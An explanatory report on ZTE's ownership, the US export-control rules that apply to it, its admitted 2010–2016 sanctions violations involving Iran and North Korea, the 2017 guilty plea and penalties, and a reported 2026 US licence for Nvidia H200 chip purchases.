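# ZTE's record of US export violations and its 2026 licence to buy Nvidia H200 chips

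## ZTE and the US export rules that apply to it

ZTE Corporation, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending US technology to Iran. In 2018 the US government cut it off from American suppliers for about three months. On 14 July 2026 Reuters reported, citing documents and two unnamed sources, that the US government had permitted a ZTE unit to buy the H200, a data-centre chip sold by the American company Nvidia for training and running large AI models (*ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show*).

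### The company

ZTE was founded in 1985 and is based in Shenzhen. Its main customers are phone companies, which buy radio units for 4G and 5G masts, core systems that route calls and data, and optical links and routers that carry traffic between cities. It also makes phones (under the Nubia and Red Magic brands), home broadband boxes, servers and whole data centres. ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at RMB 133.9 billion, roughly $19 billion, and the workforce at 65,095, nearly half of them in research and development. Phones and home devices made up about a quarter of revenue. ZTE says it does business in more than 160 countries and regions.

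ZTE is shifting to a strategy it calls "connectivity + computing", in which computing means servers, switches and data centres for AI. Revenue from government and corporate customers doubled in 2025, while net profit fell by a third to RMB 5.6 billion, which ZTE attributes partly to the changing mix of its business.

ZTE's largest shareholder, with 20.09%, is a holding company called Zhongxingxin Telecom, which has four owners. Zhongxing WXT, a private company whose legal representative is ZTE's founder Hou Weigui, owns 49% of it. Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Research Institute, a state-owned developer of integrated circuits and computers, owns 34%. The institute belongs to China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main contractor for China's space programme. Shenzhen Aerospace Guangyu, a state-owned firm under the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation,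 owns 14.5%, and an investment partnership owns the remaining 2.5%.

The two state-owned holders own 48.5% of Zhongxingxin, which owns 20.09% of ZTE, so their indirect stake in ZTE is a little under 10%. ZTE concludes that nobody controls it, because no owner of Zhongxingxin has a majority there. Hong Kong's securities law also applies to ZTE, whose shares trade in Hong Kong as well as Shenzhen. Under that law, anyone with a third or more of the votes in a holding company counts as having an interest in all the shares it holds. ZTE's own disclosures therefore attribute nearly all of Zhongxingxin's stake to the space contractor, and also to the founder's company. Most of ZTE's shares belong to outside investors, but its leading shareholder is split almost evenly between the founder's company and two branches of the Chinese defence industry, so neither "private" nor "state-owned" fully describes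 ZTE. The shareholding is no evidence that ZTE passes technology to its shareholders, but it explains why US officials who worry about military use of American chips would examine sales to ZTE more closely.

ZTE has designed chips since 1996 and puts its own processors into routers, broadband equipment and network cards, but it has never been self-sufficient. Chip designers almost everywhere use software from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. ZTE's phones have relied on Qualcomm processors and Google's Android. The company says its servers use "mainstream" processors, a market long led by Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Parts and materials made up 82% of ZTE's cost of sales in 2025. Its largest supplier accounted for only 5% of purchases, but spending is a poor measure of dependence because a base station that lacks one cheap chip cannot ship.

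### How US law reaches a company in Shenzhen

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which countries and buyers.

The EAR apply to items, regardless of who holds them or where the holder lives. Anything on US soil is "subject to the EAR", as is anything of US origin, even after it has changed hands several times abroad. Some products made entirely outside the United States are also covered. Deregistering two of its American subsidiaries, ZTE (USA) Inc. and ZTE (TX) Inc., in 2025 therefore did not take ZTE outside the rules.

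In an example with invented prices, ZTE buys a $120 chip from an American maker, builds it into a $1,000 router in Shenzhen, and sells the router to a phone company in Iran.

Shipping a chip from the United States to China is an export. An ordinary networking chip often needs no licence for this, because the requirement depends on the item's technical class, destination, buyer and intended use. Sending the chip on from China to Iran is a re-export, the shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. Nearly everything on BIS's control list needs a licence for Iran. A chip that needed no licence to reach ZTE in China can therefore need one to go on to Iran, and ZTE is responsible for applying for it.

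If ZTE sends the chip loose, as a spare part, there is nothing to calculate, since it remains a US item. Once the chip is inside a Chinese-made router, the answer turns on the share of US content, under what lawyers call the *de minimis* rule:

controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product = $120 ÷ $1,000 = 12%

For Iran and a handful of other countries under embargo or similar restrictions, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR when that share exceeds 10%. For most of the world the threshold is 25%. ZTE's router is therefore subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran, and outside them if it goes to Brazil. Only those US parts count that would themselves need a licence for the destination in question, so the share can change with the customer. American software that comes with the router goes into the sum too. (For a few sensitive kinds of item there is no threshold, and any amount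 of US content is enough.)

ZTE's engineers could therefore take the router back outside this rule by replacing enough American parts with non-American ones to get below the threshold. Under US export law, ZTE could trade with Iran but needed a licence to do so with American goods. Separate US sanctions penalise foreign companies for particular kinds of Iranian business, whatever the goods contain.

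A product with no American parts can also fall under the EAR. The foreign direct product rules cover some products made with particular US technology or software, or in a factory that depends on US equipment. BIS applies these rules to some named buyers and some classes of product, including advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures it. Without such rules, the US government would find it much harder to control a shipment straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

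The Chinese government objects to these rules as "long-arm jurisdiction". The American reply is, roughly, that anyone who wants American technology must accept the conditions attached to it. In practice, BIS enforces those conditions through suppliers. It cannot search an office in Shenzhen at will, but it can order Qualcomm or Nvidia to stop shipping to ZTE, and those companies have strong reasons to comply.

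### Sanctions, the Entity List and denial orders

If ZTE ships the router to Iran without a licence, it breaks the EAR and very probably the Treasury's rules as well. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US economic sanctions, and its Iran regulations bar foreign companies from re-exporting controlled US goods there when they know, or have reason to know, where the goods are going. The restriction here depends on the destination, so it would apply equally to a Finnish or Korean router maker. The American chip maker is liable too if it sold the chip knowing that the router was going to Iran. During the years of ZTE's illegal sales, the OFAC and BIS rules both rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and prosecutors can treat a wilful breach of that act as a crime. OFAC also has its own blacklist, which freezes a company's US assets and bars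 Americans from almost any dealings with it, but it has not used this against ZTE.

The Entity List, which BIS maintains, applies to the chip's first shipment. It names foreign parties to whom suppliers may send controlled items only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses. With ZTE on the list, the American maker needs a licence to send it the $120 chip in Shenzhen, even if the factory next door can receive the same chip without one. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote, without a court finding it guilty. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activity against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of it. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

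A denial order is harsher than an Entity List listing, and BIS mostly uses it to punish violations. It bars the named party from taking part in any transaction in items subject to the EAR, and it bars everyone else from supplying that party with them. An American chipmaker can no longer apply for a licence in the usual way. Under such an order against ZTE, a distributor in Singapore could not sell it the chip from stock, an American engineer could not repair or update the US equipment it already owned, and ZTE could not sell a router subject to the EAR to anyone, in Iran or elsewhere.

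BIS can also suspend a denial order and activate it only if the party breaks the terms of its settlement. Until then, chip shipments can continue. ZTE was under a suspended order in February 2025, when its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun Telecom (2025) posted a management statement for staff. The statement, signed by ZTE's chairman and president, lists the possible consequences of a violation: fines, prison, a place on a restricted list, or "re-imposition of the Suspended Denial Order". It adds that an outside coordinator appointed by BIS will continue to audit the company, sometimes without notice.

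The licence reported in July 2026 is consistent with the suspended order against ZTE. ZTE would lose every American supplier if the order took effect, but while it is suspended, BIS can still license sales to the company.

### Export licences and ZTE Kangxun

An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or series of transactions. It specifies the item, quantity, parties and end use, and often carries further conditions. The seller normally applies, and under the EAR only someone in the United States can apply to export goods from the country. A foreign company can apply for its own re-exports, so ZTE could in principle have asked BIS for a licence to send the router to Iran, though it would have had little chance of getting one.

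BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on licence applications and judges them under a policy that the regulations usually set in advance for the type of item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they judge it on stated conditions without presuming refusal. A change from one policy to the other can reverse the likely outcome for a buyer even if its record has not changed.

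"ZTE's licence" is therefore shorthand, since Nvidia ordinarily holds the licence and the Chinese company appears in it as a customer whom BIS has cleared. According to Reuters' *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in March 2026 that Nvidia had been licensed for "many customers in China". Licences can also cap the quantity. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which relays an earlier Reuters report about other buyers, gives a ceiling of 75,000 chips, bought from Nvidia or through intermediaries. A licence does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver chips, and it can go unused because Chinese authorities review H200 imports separately.

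The ZTE unit that Reuters named in July 2026 is ZTE Kangxun Telecom. The choice is unsurprising, because Kangxun says it buys ZTE's raw materials, inspects and warehouses them, assembles circuit boards, and resells materials. The $120 chip in the example would most likely go to Kangxun's warehouse first.

Kangxun is a purchasing arm of ZTE, so its name is little indication of what the H200s are for. It could be buying them for ZTE's business selling AI training servers or for ZTE's work developing language models, which have between 2 billion and 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Passing the chips to a different Chinese company could also require permission under the EAR, which treat a change of end user or end use within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer".

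BIS, which handles these applications, had already restricted exports to Kangxun twice. It added Kangxun and its parent, ZTE, to the Entity List in March 2016, and named Kangxun again in the denial order of April 2018.

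## How ZTE sold US technology to Iran and North Korea, 2010–2016

Between January 2010 and January 2016 ZTE sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran without a US licence. For most of that time it also supplied North Korea with telecoms equipment containing American parts. ZTE Kangxun, the unit that Reuters named as an H200 customer in 2026, bought the American goods for the Iranian scheme from early on.

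ZTE has admitted most of what follows. Its chairman signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, the statement of facts that accompanied the company's guilty plea in March 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, issued the same month, includes a 16-page charging letter. Both companies admitted every allegation in the letter and agreed not to deny the allegations in public.

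### Two networks for Iran

ZTE had two main customers in Iran. One was the Telecommunications Company of Iran (TCI), which ran the country's fixed lines and was its largest internet provider. A consortium under the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, owned a majority of TCI. The other, later known as Rightel, was a mobile operator set up by a state-owned social security fund. It had won Iran's third mobile licence and wanted a 3G network for Tehran and eight other cities.

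Rightel signed a framework agreement with ZTE on 22 November 2010. Four months earlier, ZTE's chief executive had met Rightel officials and stressed ZTE's connection to the Chinese government and its ability to bring in Chinese bank loans. ZTE agreed to provide 85% of the financing. The agreement had a stated value of nearly $2 billion, but ZTE won only part of the work. Its first order, for 1,002 cell sites, came to about $165 million.

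TCI signed the contract on 28 December 2010, agreeing to pay about $130 million to expand its existing networks. An amendment raised the price to about $160 million. A later amendment kept that price but replaced some of ZTE's own equipment with more American goods. The contract also included ZXMT, a surveillance system for law enforcement that ZTE made itself.

The American goods included servers, switches, routers, microprocessors and databases. Some were on BIS's control list for national security, encryption or anti-terrorism reasons. BIS concluded that neither customer would have signed without the American goods. OFAC, which published its own settlement with ZTE, found that many of the goods had no suitable foreign substitute, and that the Iranians asked for American products even where the network did not need them.

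The Justice Department added up what the goods cost ZTE. In the second period ZTE worked through Far East Cable, a large Chinese manufacturer.

| Customer and period | Shipments (approx.) | Cost of all goods | Cost of US-origin goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCI, 2010–2012 | 131 | $19.8 million | $11.5 million |
| Rightel, 2010–2012 | 20 | $25.4 million | $11.8 million |
| TCI through Far East Cable, 2014–2016 | 10 | $13.7 million | $6.3 million |
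| Rightel through Far East Cable, 2014–2016 | 24 | $11.1 million | $2.7 million |

American goods made up about 46% of the cost of these shipments. One shipment to Rightel in July 2011 contained $9.1 million of American goods, more than a quarter of the six-year total, while dozens of others contained less than $1,000 worth.

The $32 million figure understates ZTE's business in Iran because it excludes ZTE's own equipment, services and profit. TCI alone paid ZTE $68.2 million for shipments and services in 2010–2012.

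OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 7, 2017* gives a higher figure, $39.6 million across 251 transactions. The Justice Department's figures cover about 185 shipments to two customers, whereas OFAC refers to contracts with "numerous" Iranian companies, so the gap probably comes from sales to other customers. OFAC also counted more than 21.2 million individual items, at an average of under $2 each. Only 274,735 of them were on BIS's control list, so most must have been small, ordinary components.

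The US embargo on Iran covers even ordinary components. It forbids exporting goods of any kind from the United States to a third country when the person involved knows they are meant for Iran. ZTE ordered American parts in bulk, weekly or monthly, for all its contracts worldwide. It admitted knowing when it placed those orders that some of the parts would go to Iran.

### Hiding behind other companies

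ZTE's managers knew that they needed licences but thought they were practically impossible to get. They had also had one warning in 2005, when an American supplier discovered that ZTE had used its goods in sanctioned countries, and four others when the Hong Kong port authorities seized goods that ZTE was trying to re-export. OFAC found these episodes in internal papers, where ZTE called them export control crises.

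ZTE planned to use what it called an "isolation company" to avoid being linked to the American goods. The first was Beijing 8 Star, which two ZTE employees had registered in 2009 as a side business. ZTE put money into it and took control. Beijing 8 Star signed both Iranian contracts, along with ZTE, its Tehran subsidiary ZTE Parsian, and the customer. On paper, ZTE supplied its own equipment, ZTE Parsian handled services and local purchases, and Beijing 8 Star supplied "relevant third-party equipment", which mostly meant American goods.

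The plan failed because Beijing 8 Star had no credit history or reputation, even in China, and suppliers would not deal with it. ZTE also expected customs officers to stop Beijing 8 Star's shipments. It therefore gave the purchasing to ZTE Kangxun and itself sent the more sensitive American goods to Iran, because it thought customs would be less suspicious of a well-known company. ZTE ended up shipping most of the American goods under both contracts.

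ZTE staff packed American items between foreign ones to hide them if an officer opened the container, and left the American items off the customs declarations. They listed those items on a second packing list inside the container, for the customer and ZTE's staff in Iran. Meanwhile, Beijing 8 Star sent foreign-made goods of the same value, which helped make the paperwork look right.

Inside ZTE, "YL" stood for Iran, and a team called the YL Front Line was responsible for getting American equipment there. A logistics memo of October 2010 told employees to order recognisable American brands in batches, under the names of other clients. It also noted that ZTE then had projects in all 30 of Iran's provinces.

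### Exposure in 2012 and the return to Iran

Reuters exposed the scheme in March 2012, when it reported on the TCI contract and on a 907-page ZTE packing list that included many American hardware and software products. The list matches a July 2011 shipment that contained about $4 million of American goods. Reuters also reported that the ZXMT surveillance system had American components.

A ZTE spokesman said the next day that the company would "curtail" its business in Iran. ZTE later added that it no longer sought new customers there and was limiting its work for existing ones (Fortune, 2016). ZTE did not promise to stop in either statement. According to OFAC, however, ZTE also told US agencies and the public in 2012 that it was winding down its re-exports of American goods to Iran.

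BIS subpoenaed ZTE's American subsidiary for the contract and the packing list. Federal prosecutors in Texas opened a grand jury investigation, and in August 2012 the FBI demanded the subsidiary's records of all sales to Iran. Agents searched several of its offices in late 2014. Around the time of a search, someone in ZTE's legal department in Shenzhen called at least one employee in the United States and told him to leave the country.

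ZTE suspended its shipments of American goods to Iran in May 2012. It took back some equipment from TCI but none from Rightel, and ZTE Parsian kept servicing the networks. That summer the company made everyone involved in Iranian sales sign a non-disclosure agreement, with a penalty of 1 million renminbi (about $150,000) for breaking it.

The pause lasted a little over two years. By mid-2013 ZTE Parsian, under pressure from its customers, was urging head office to resume. A group of executives and in-house lawyers travelled to Tehran to look at the projects. The lawyers, including the executive vice-president who ran the legal department, came back opposed to resuming. Other managers worried about penalty clauses in the Iranian contracts and bank guarantees of ZTE's performance. In November 2013, after a meeting chaired by the chief executive, ZTE decided to resume.

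This time ZTE wanted an intermediary that suppliers and customs officers would find credible. A committee compared candidates on sales volume, size, cost and willingness to cooperate, and chose Far East Cable, whose parent company traded on the Shanghai stock exchange. The two companies signed an agreement worth about $163 million in December 2013. It looked like a domestic Chinese sale, did not mention Iran, and required Far East Cable to obey all export laws, including American ones.

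Far East Cable then signed its own contracts with TCI and Rightel. Starting in the summer of 2014, it collected the goods from ZTE's warehouse and sent them on. ZTE removed its logo from the boxes and letters. It stopped using "YL", wrote "Qatar" for Iran, and left the names of Iranian customers out of its sales system.

ZTE claimed in its settlement admissions that Far East Cable knew about the US investigation all along. Far East Cable was not a party to that settlement, and BIS charged it separately in August 2022 with 18 violations involving more than $9.7 million of goods, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Charges Chinese Company With Export Violations, Aiding ZTE* (2022). The Justice Department counted a similar amount, $9 million of American goods, for the same period.

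### Lies to investigators and to ZTE's own lawyers

Starting in August 2014, ZTE's outside lawyers told prosecutors and federal agents in a series of meetings that ZTE had stopped doing business with Iran. The lawyers believed this, but senior ZTE managers had reviewed and approved the statements beforehand, knowing they were false.

ZTE sent shipments within days or weeks of its denials, according to the records attached to the plea. Lawyers met officials on 2 December 2014, two days after a consignment for Rightel that included $655,000 of American goods. On 8 July 2015 one of ZTE's in-house lawyers told the Justice Department that the company was complying with US law, and another consignment followed on 10 July. The last one left ZTE's warehouse on 29 January 2016, three weeks after the outside lawyers again assured the government that the trade was over.

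Prosecutors charged the statement of 8 July 2015 as a separate crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, which set out the criminal charges, lists it as the third count, after conspiracy to export illegally and obstruction of justice.

The obstruction count concerned ZTE's records of its business with Iran. At its outside lawyers' request, ZTE had hired a forensic accounting firm to search its computer systems for sales to Iran, and the lawyers passed the results to the government. In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give the accountants wider access. In response, ZTE's chief executive told senior managers that the IT department had to hide all information about its business with Iran after March 2012.

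A team of 13 people, which ZTE named the "contract data induction team", removed the records from the databases. ZTE set the team's email accounts to delete messages every night. Members signed non-disclosure agreements with the same 1 million renminbi penalty that ZTE had used in 2012. The accountants then worked from a falsified database, and on 8 January and 18 March 2016 the lawyers unknowingly gave the government false sales figures.

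On ZTE's instructions, its lawyers told prosecutors the truth on 6 April 2016, four weeks after the company was put on the Entity List. OFAC gave ZTE credit for cooperating after March 2016 but none for coming forward voluntarily. The timing suggests that management acted because the listing threatened ZTE's supplies, after four years of subpoenas and searches had failed to persuade it.

### North Korea

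In its charging letter, BIS also accused ZTE of supplying North Korea on 283 occasions between February 2010 and June 2015. ZTE built American parts into telecoms equipment and handed it over at its sites in China to employees or agents of Korea Posts and Telecommunications, a North Korean state company, knowing that it would be taken across the border by road. Any item subject to the EAR needed a licence for North Korea, and ZTE had none.

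The charging letter does not describe the equipment in detail. It gives the control-list categories of the American parts, which cover electronics, computers, telecoms and encryption, and says that some parts were not on the list. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) mentions routers, microprocessors and servers directly after the 283 shipments, but it may be describing the case as a whole, because the charging letter uses almost the same words about Iran.

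The record on North Korea is much thinner than the one on Iran, which includes contracts, payments, dated lists of shipments with values, and an account of who decided what. For North Korea, BIS gives only the number of shipments, a range of dates, the customer and the route. It does not give the value of the goods, describe a front company or identify a contract. The criminal charges do not cover North Korea.

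BIS's evidence that ZTE knew it was breaking the law on North Korea is also general. It cites a report signed by ZTE's chief executive in 2011, which lists North Korea among the countries for which ZTE had to apply for re-export licences, and a supply contract with an American chip company that included a warning that the chips came under US export law. Neither document concerns a particular North Korean sale. But ZTE admitted the violations, so there is little reason to doubt that the shipments happened, though their size and importance are hard to judge.

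BIS charged ZTE with 380 violations, but the total can mislead because BIS counted each North Korean shipment separately and the entire six-year Iranian conspiracy as a single violation. Another 96 violations were for evasion. North Korea therefore accounts for three-quarters of the total, although the Iran case was better documented and was the only one that prosecutors took to court.

### ZTE's internal documents

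In March 2016, BIS published the 2011 report and another ZTE document in Chinese and English. It called them the principal bases for putting ZTE on the Entity List, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016). In *U.S. Export Controls Restrictions Imposed on Chinese Telecommunications Giant ZTE*, the law firm Akin Gump called it unusual for BIS to release this kind of evidence.

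ZTE's legal department drafted the "Report Regarding Comprehensive Reorganization and Standardization of the Company Export Control Related Matters", which four senior executives signed in August and September 2011. According to a summary of Mozur's *U.S. Restricts Sales to ZTE, Saying It Breached Sanctions* (2016), the report acknowledged that ZTE had current projects in all five countries under a US embargo (Iran, Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba) and called Iran the biggest risk. The report warned of large fines, prison for senior managers and a place on the American "blacklist".

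The report described the risks accurately, then proposed finding better isolation companies. It assigned more than 70 named employees from over 20 departments to committees for the embargoed projects and offered an award of 400,000 renminbi (about $64,000) for completing the work. In March 2017 BIS put Shi Lirong, chief executive when the report was signed, on the Entity List for approving it, according to the law firm WSGR.

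The second document, "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance", used Iran as its example and compared two ways of arranging a sale. In the "semi-detached" model, ZTE openly sold uncontrolled goods to the customer while a partner company supplied the controlled ones. In the "completely detached" model, more intermediaries separated ZTE from the customer, so the two appeared to have no dealings. The proposal criticised ZTE for not following even the semi-detached model. ZTE had sent controlled goods straight to Iran, which the proposal said could easily prompt a US investigation. ZTE's later arrangement with Far East Cable was closer to the completely detached model.

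One of the documents described a firm code-named "F7" as an example of how to use front companies in sanctioned countries. The New York Times found evidence that F7 was Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese competitor (Morris, 2016, *Documents Implicate China's Huawei in Concealing Sanctioned Trade*).

The documents were good evidence of a plan when BIS released them, but weaker evidence that ZTE had carried it out. A senior Commerce Department official declined to tell reporters whether it had. A year later ZTE admitted that it had, and its admissions showed that the methods it used were clumsier than the ones it had planned.

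### The Entity List and the temporary licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four companies to the Entity List on 8 March 2016. Visual Compliance's *Additions to the Entity List* (2016) names them as ZTE Corporation, ZTE Kangxun, ZTE Parsian and Beijing 8 Star. Exporters now needed a licence to send them any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS would presumptively deny applications. Far East Cable was not on the list. Iran Watch later counted at least two unlisted companies that had helped ZTE supply Iran and North Korea.

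The listing threatened ZTE's whole business. Akin Gump cited Bloomberg figures showing that American suppliers provided 43% of the inputs for the phones and networking equipment ZTE made in China, and that ZTE bought more than $450 million of American goods a quarter. China's Ministry of Commerce protested against the listing.

The full restrictions on ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun lasted 16 days. On 24 March 2016 BIS issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that any supplier could use without applying. It returned sales to the two companies to the rules in force on 7 March, the day before the listing, until 30 June. Chips that had needed no licence before the listing could again be sold to them without one. The temporary licence did not cover ZTE Parsian or Beijing 8 Star, and it did not legalise re-exports to Iran.

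The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2016) explains that ZTE had asked to come off the list and had made "binding commitments" to the US government. BIS could renew the licence if it judged that ZTE was keeping these commitments and cooperating.

An official signed that rule on 21 March, three days after ZTE's lawyers presented the false sales figures. BIS did not yet know that ZTE had resumed sales to Iran or that it had deleted the evidence over the winter. The 2017 charging letter treats this deception as part of the offence because it helped ZTE keep receiving American goods that the listing would have blocked.

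BIS kept renewing the licence even after ZTE confessed in April 2016. It granted the fourth extension in February 2017, according to JD Supra's *Continuation of ZTE General License Until March 29, 2017*. BIS removed ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List on the day that extension ran out, after ZTE had pleaded guilty, but left ZTE Parsian and Beijing 8 Star on it.

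## The guilty plea and settlement of March 2017

In a settlement with the US government on 7 March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes and to pay civil penalties to BIS and OFAC. The settlement's penalties totalled $1.19 billion, of which ZTE had to pay $892 million within about three months. In return it came off the Entity List and kept its American suppliers.

The supply cutoff of March 2016 led ZTE to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*, and the threat of another cutoff determined when the settlement was completed. According to ZTE (2017), OFAC's agreement took effect immediately, but BIS would not issue its order until a judge had approved the plea. Only then would BIS recommend taking ZTE off the Entity List. The temporary licence that let ZTE keep receiving American goods ran out on 29 March. ZTE pleaded guilty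 in Dallas on 22 March, according to Daniels's *ZTE Cops To Sanctions Violation In $892M Iran Sales Penalty* (2017). BIS signed its order the next day and removed ZTE from the list on 29 March.

### The plea

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* covers three crimes: conspiracy to export illegally, obstruction of justice and a false statement to federal investigators. At trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that ZTE wilfully joined a plan to send American goods to Iran without a licence, that it knew of the grand jury investigation and corruptly tried to impede it, and that its false statement was deliberate, relevant to the investigation and meant to mislead. ZTE admitted all of this and gave up its right to a trial and, with narrow exceptions, to an appeal.

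Only the parent company, ZTE Corporation, pleaded guilty. ZTE Kangxun was a party to the BIS and OFAC settlements and admitted the 380 export violations jointly with its parent, but it has no criminal conviction from this case.

The OFAC settlement contains no such admission. The *Settlement Agreement* refers to 251 "apparent violations" and releases ZTE from civil liability for them "without any finding of fault". The omission makes little practical difference, because ZTE admitted much the same conduct to the other two agencies.

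In return, prosecutors promised not to charge ZTE or its subsidiaries again over the conduct in the case, or over anything else that ZTE had disclosed or the Justice Department already knew about. The promise probably covered the North Korean shipments, which BIS had described in its charging letter. If so, ZTE could face only a civil penalty for them.

### How the $1.19 billion added up

| Agency | Penalty | Suspended | To pay in 2017 |
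|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $661,000,000 | $300,000,000 | $361,000,000 |
| Justice Department | $430,488,798 | none | $430,488,798 |
| OFAC | $100,871,266 | none | $100,871,266 |
| Total | $1,192,360,064 | $300,000,000 | $892,360,064 |

The Justice Department's share consisted of a fine of $286,992,532 and a forfeiture of $143,496,266, which takes away the proceeds of the crime. The law capped the fine for conspiracy at $1 million or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever was greatest. ZTE's fine was exactly twice its forfeiture, which suggests that prosecutors put its gain at about $143 million and asked for the maximum. The federal guidelines that normally determine corporate fines do not apply to export evasion, so prosecutors and ZTE agreed on a sentence and asked the judge to accept it.

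OFAC's penalty was also close to its maximum, which was $106,180,280. OFAC considered the case egregious and noted that ZTE had not come forward voluntarily, so its rules required the calculation to start from the full amount. It then reduced the penalty by exactly 5% because ZTE had received no OFAC penalty in the previous five years, had agreed to extend the legal time limits by 803 days, and had cooperated and set up a compliance programme near the end.

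BIS did not explain in its order how it arrived at $661 million. Its charging letter gives the maximum penalty as $289,238 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $289,238 each, the 380 violations would total about $110 million. The rest probably depended on the single conspiracy charge, which covered Iranian contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The $892 million was about 28 times what ZTE had paid for the American goods it sent to Iran, and six times the gain that the forfeiture implies. ZTE must have lost a great deal of money on its Iranian business in the end. The fine was also larger than expected, yet ZTE's Hong Kong shares rose 6% on the news, according to *China's ZTE pleads guilty, settles U.S. sanctions case for nearly $900 million* (Freifeld and Jiang, 2017). The settlement was not the only cause, since ZTE had also reported strong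 underlying earnings, but investors evidently preferred a very large penalty to the risk of the company losing its suppliers.

### Comparison with earlier cases

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) called the BIS portion of the settlement the largest civil penalty BIS had ever imposed, and the combined $1.19 billion the largest fine and forfeiture in any US export control case. That total includes the suspended $300 million, but Reuters' *US experts resign from monitoring China's ZTE Corp* (2017) describes even the nearly $900 million that ZTE had to pay as the largest penalty of its kind. The criminal fine was the largest in any prosecution under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*.

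The previous record under that act was held by a subsidiary of the oilfield services company Schlumberger. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2015 over its business with Iran and Sudan, paid a fine of $155 million and forfeited half that amount. ZTE's fine was nearly twice as large. Its penalty was exceptional for a company that had shipped goods, but banks had paid far more for breaking US sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the American financial system on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

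Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented the settlement as a warning to other companies. "The games are over," he said in a statement quoted in Skadden's *US Announces Record-Setting Penalties for Violations of Export Controls and Economic Sanctions* (2017).

### Probation and the monitor

ZTE's sentence included three years of corporate probation, on the condition that neither it nor its subsidiaries committed a federal felony. ZTE had to maintain an export compliance programme, and its general counsel had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was keeping to the agreement. It also had to provide documents and witnesses for American criminal investigations, including investigations of other companies.

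This duty to cooperate had an exception for Chinese state secrets, which IndustryWeek described as unusual. Eric Dubelier, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told the magazine that the Chinese government defines state secrets so broadly that the exception could cover almost anything. But he also thought the exception made sense, since the Justice Department could not force a company to break its own country's law. The BIS settlement limited the exception a little by requiring ZTE to describe any document it withheld as a state secret and confirm that it had promptly asked the Chinese government for permission to release it. The exception does not seem to have hampered the original case, in which ZTE handed over contracts, invoices and emails without any objection from Beijing.

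Probation also required a monitor. Under the terms that ZTE and the Justice Department had negotiated, ZTE would propose three suitably experienced candidates, whom the department could accept or reject. The monitor would have access to ZTE's documents, premises and staff, test its export control systems, and write three reports over three years. If the monitor found credible evidence of an unreported violation, he or she would normally tell ZTE's general counsel first, and would report the violation if ZTE did not do so within 14 business days. The monitor's three reports would generally stay confidential, so outsiders would have little way to judge whether ZTE had changed.

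Judge Ed Kinkeade rewrote these agreed terms before he approved the plea, and he appointed James Stanton, a former Texas state judge, as monitor. *ZTE Update* (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) explains that the monitor would report to the court, and that the court would settle disputes in place of the Justice Department. Reuters compared the two documents and found that the new version also dropped the requirements for the monitor's qualifications and experience. Stanton was a civil and personal injury lawyer with no experience of US trade controls. He had dedicated a book to Kinkeade, whom he called his mentor.

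Reuters' sources said ZTE and the Justice Department accepted the changes because they felt they had no choice. They had already filed the plea in Kinkeade's court, and the temporary licence was about to expire. ZTE could have lost its supplies if they had sought an alternative.

Monahan and colleagues saw Kinkeade's intervention as part of a trend towards closer judicial scrutiny of corporate plea agreements. However, the president of an association of corporate monitors told Reuters that judges very rarely change such an agreement to install their own monitor. Court supervision is not necessarily weaker than supervision by prosecutors, and Kinkeade was stern at the hearing, warning ZTE's representative that he would recommend that the Commerce Department collect the suspended $300 million if the company broke the monitoring terms. The more serious problem was that Stanton had to assess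 compliance with a technical body of law in which he had never worked.

### Audits and the suspended denial order

The settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posed the greatest risk to ZTE. BIS imposed a seven-year denial order on ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun, but suspended it for the same seven years, until March 2024. If ZTE kept to the terms for that long, BIS would waive both the order and the remaining $300 million of its penalty.

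ZTE would breach the settlement if it paid late, missed an audit, committed any other export violation, or broke its agreement with the Justice Department or OFAC. Any breach could activate the order and make the money due. The ban would last seven years from the date BIS established the breach, so a violation in the last month of probation could have cut ZTE off from its American suppliers until 2031.

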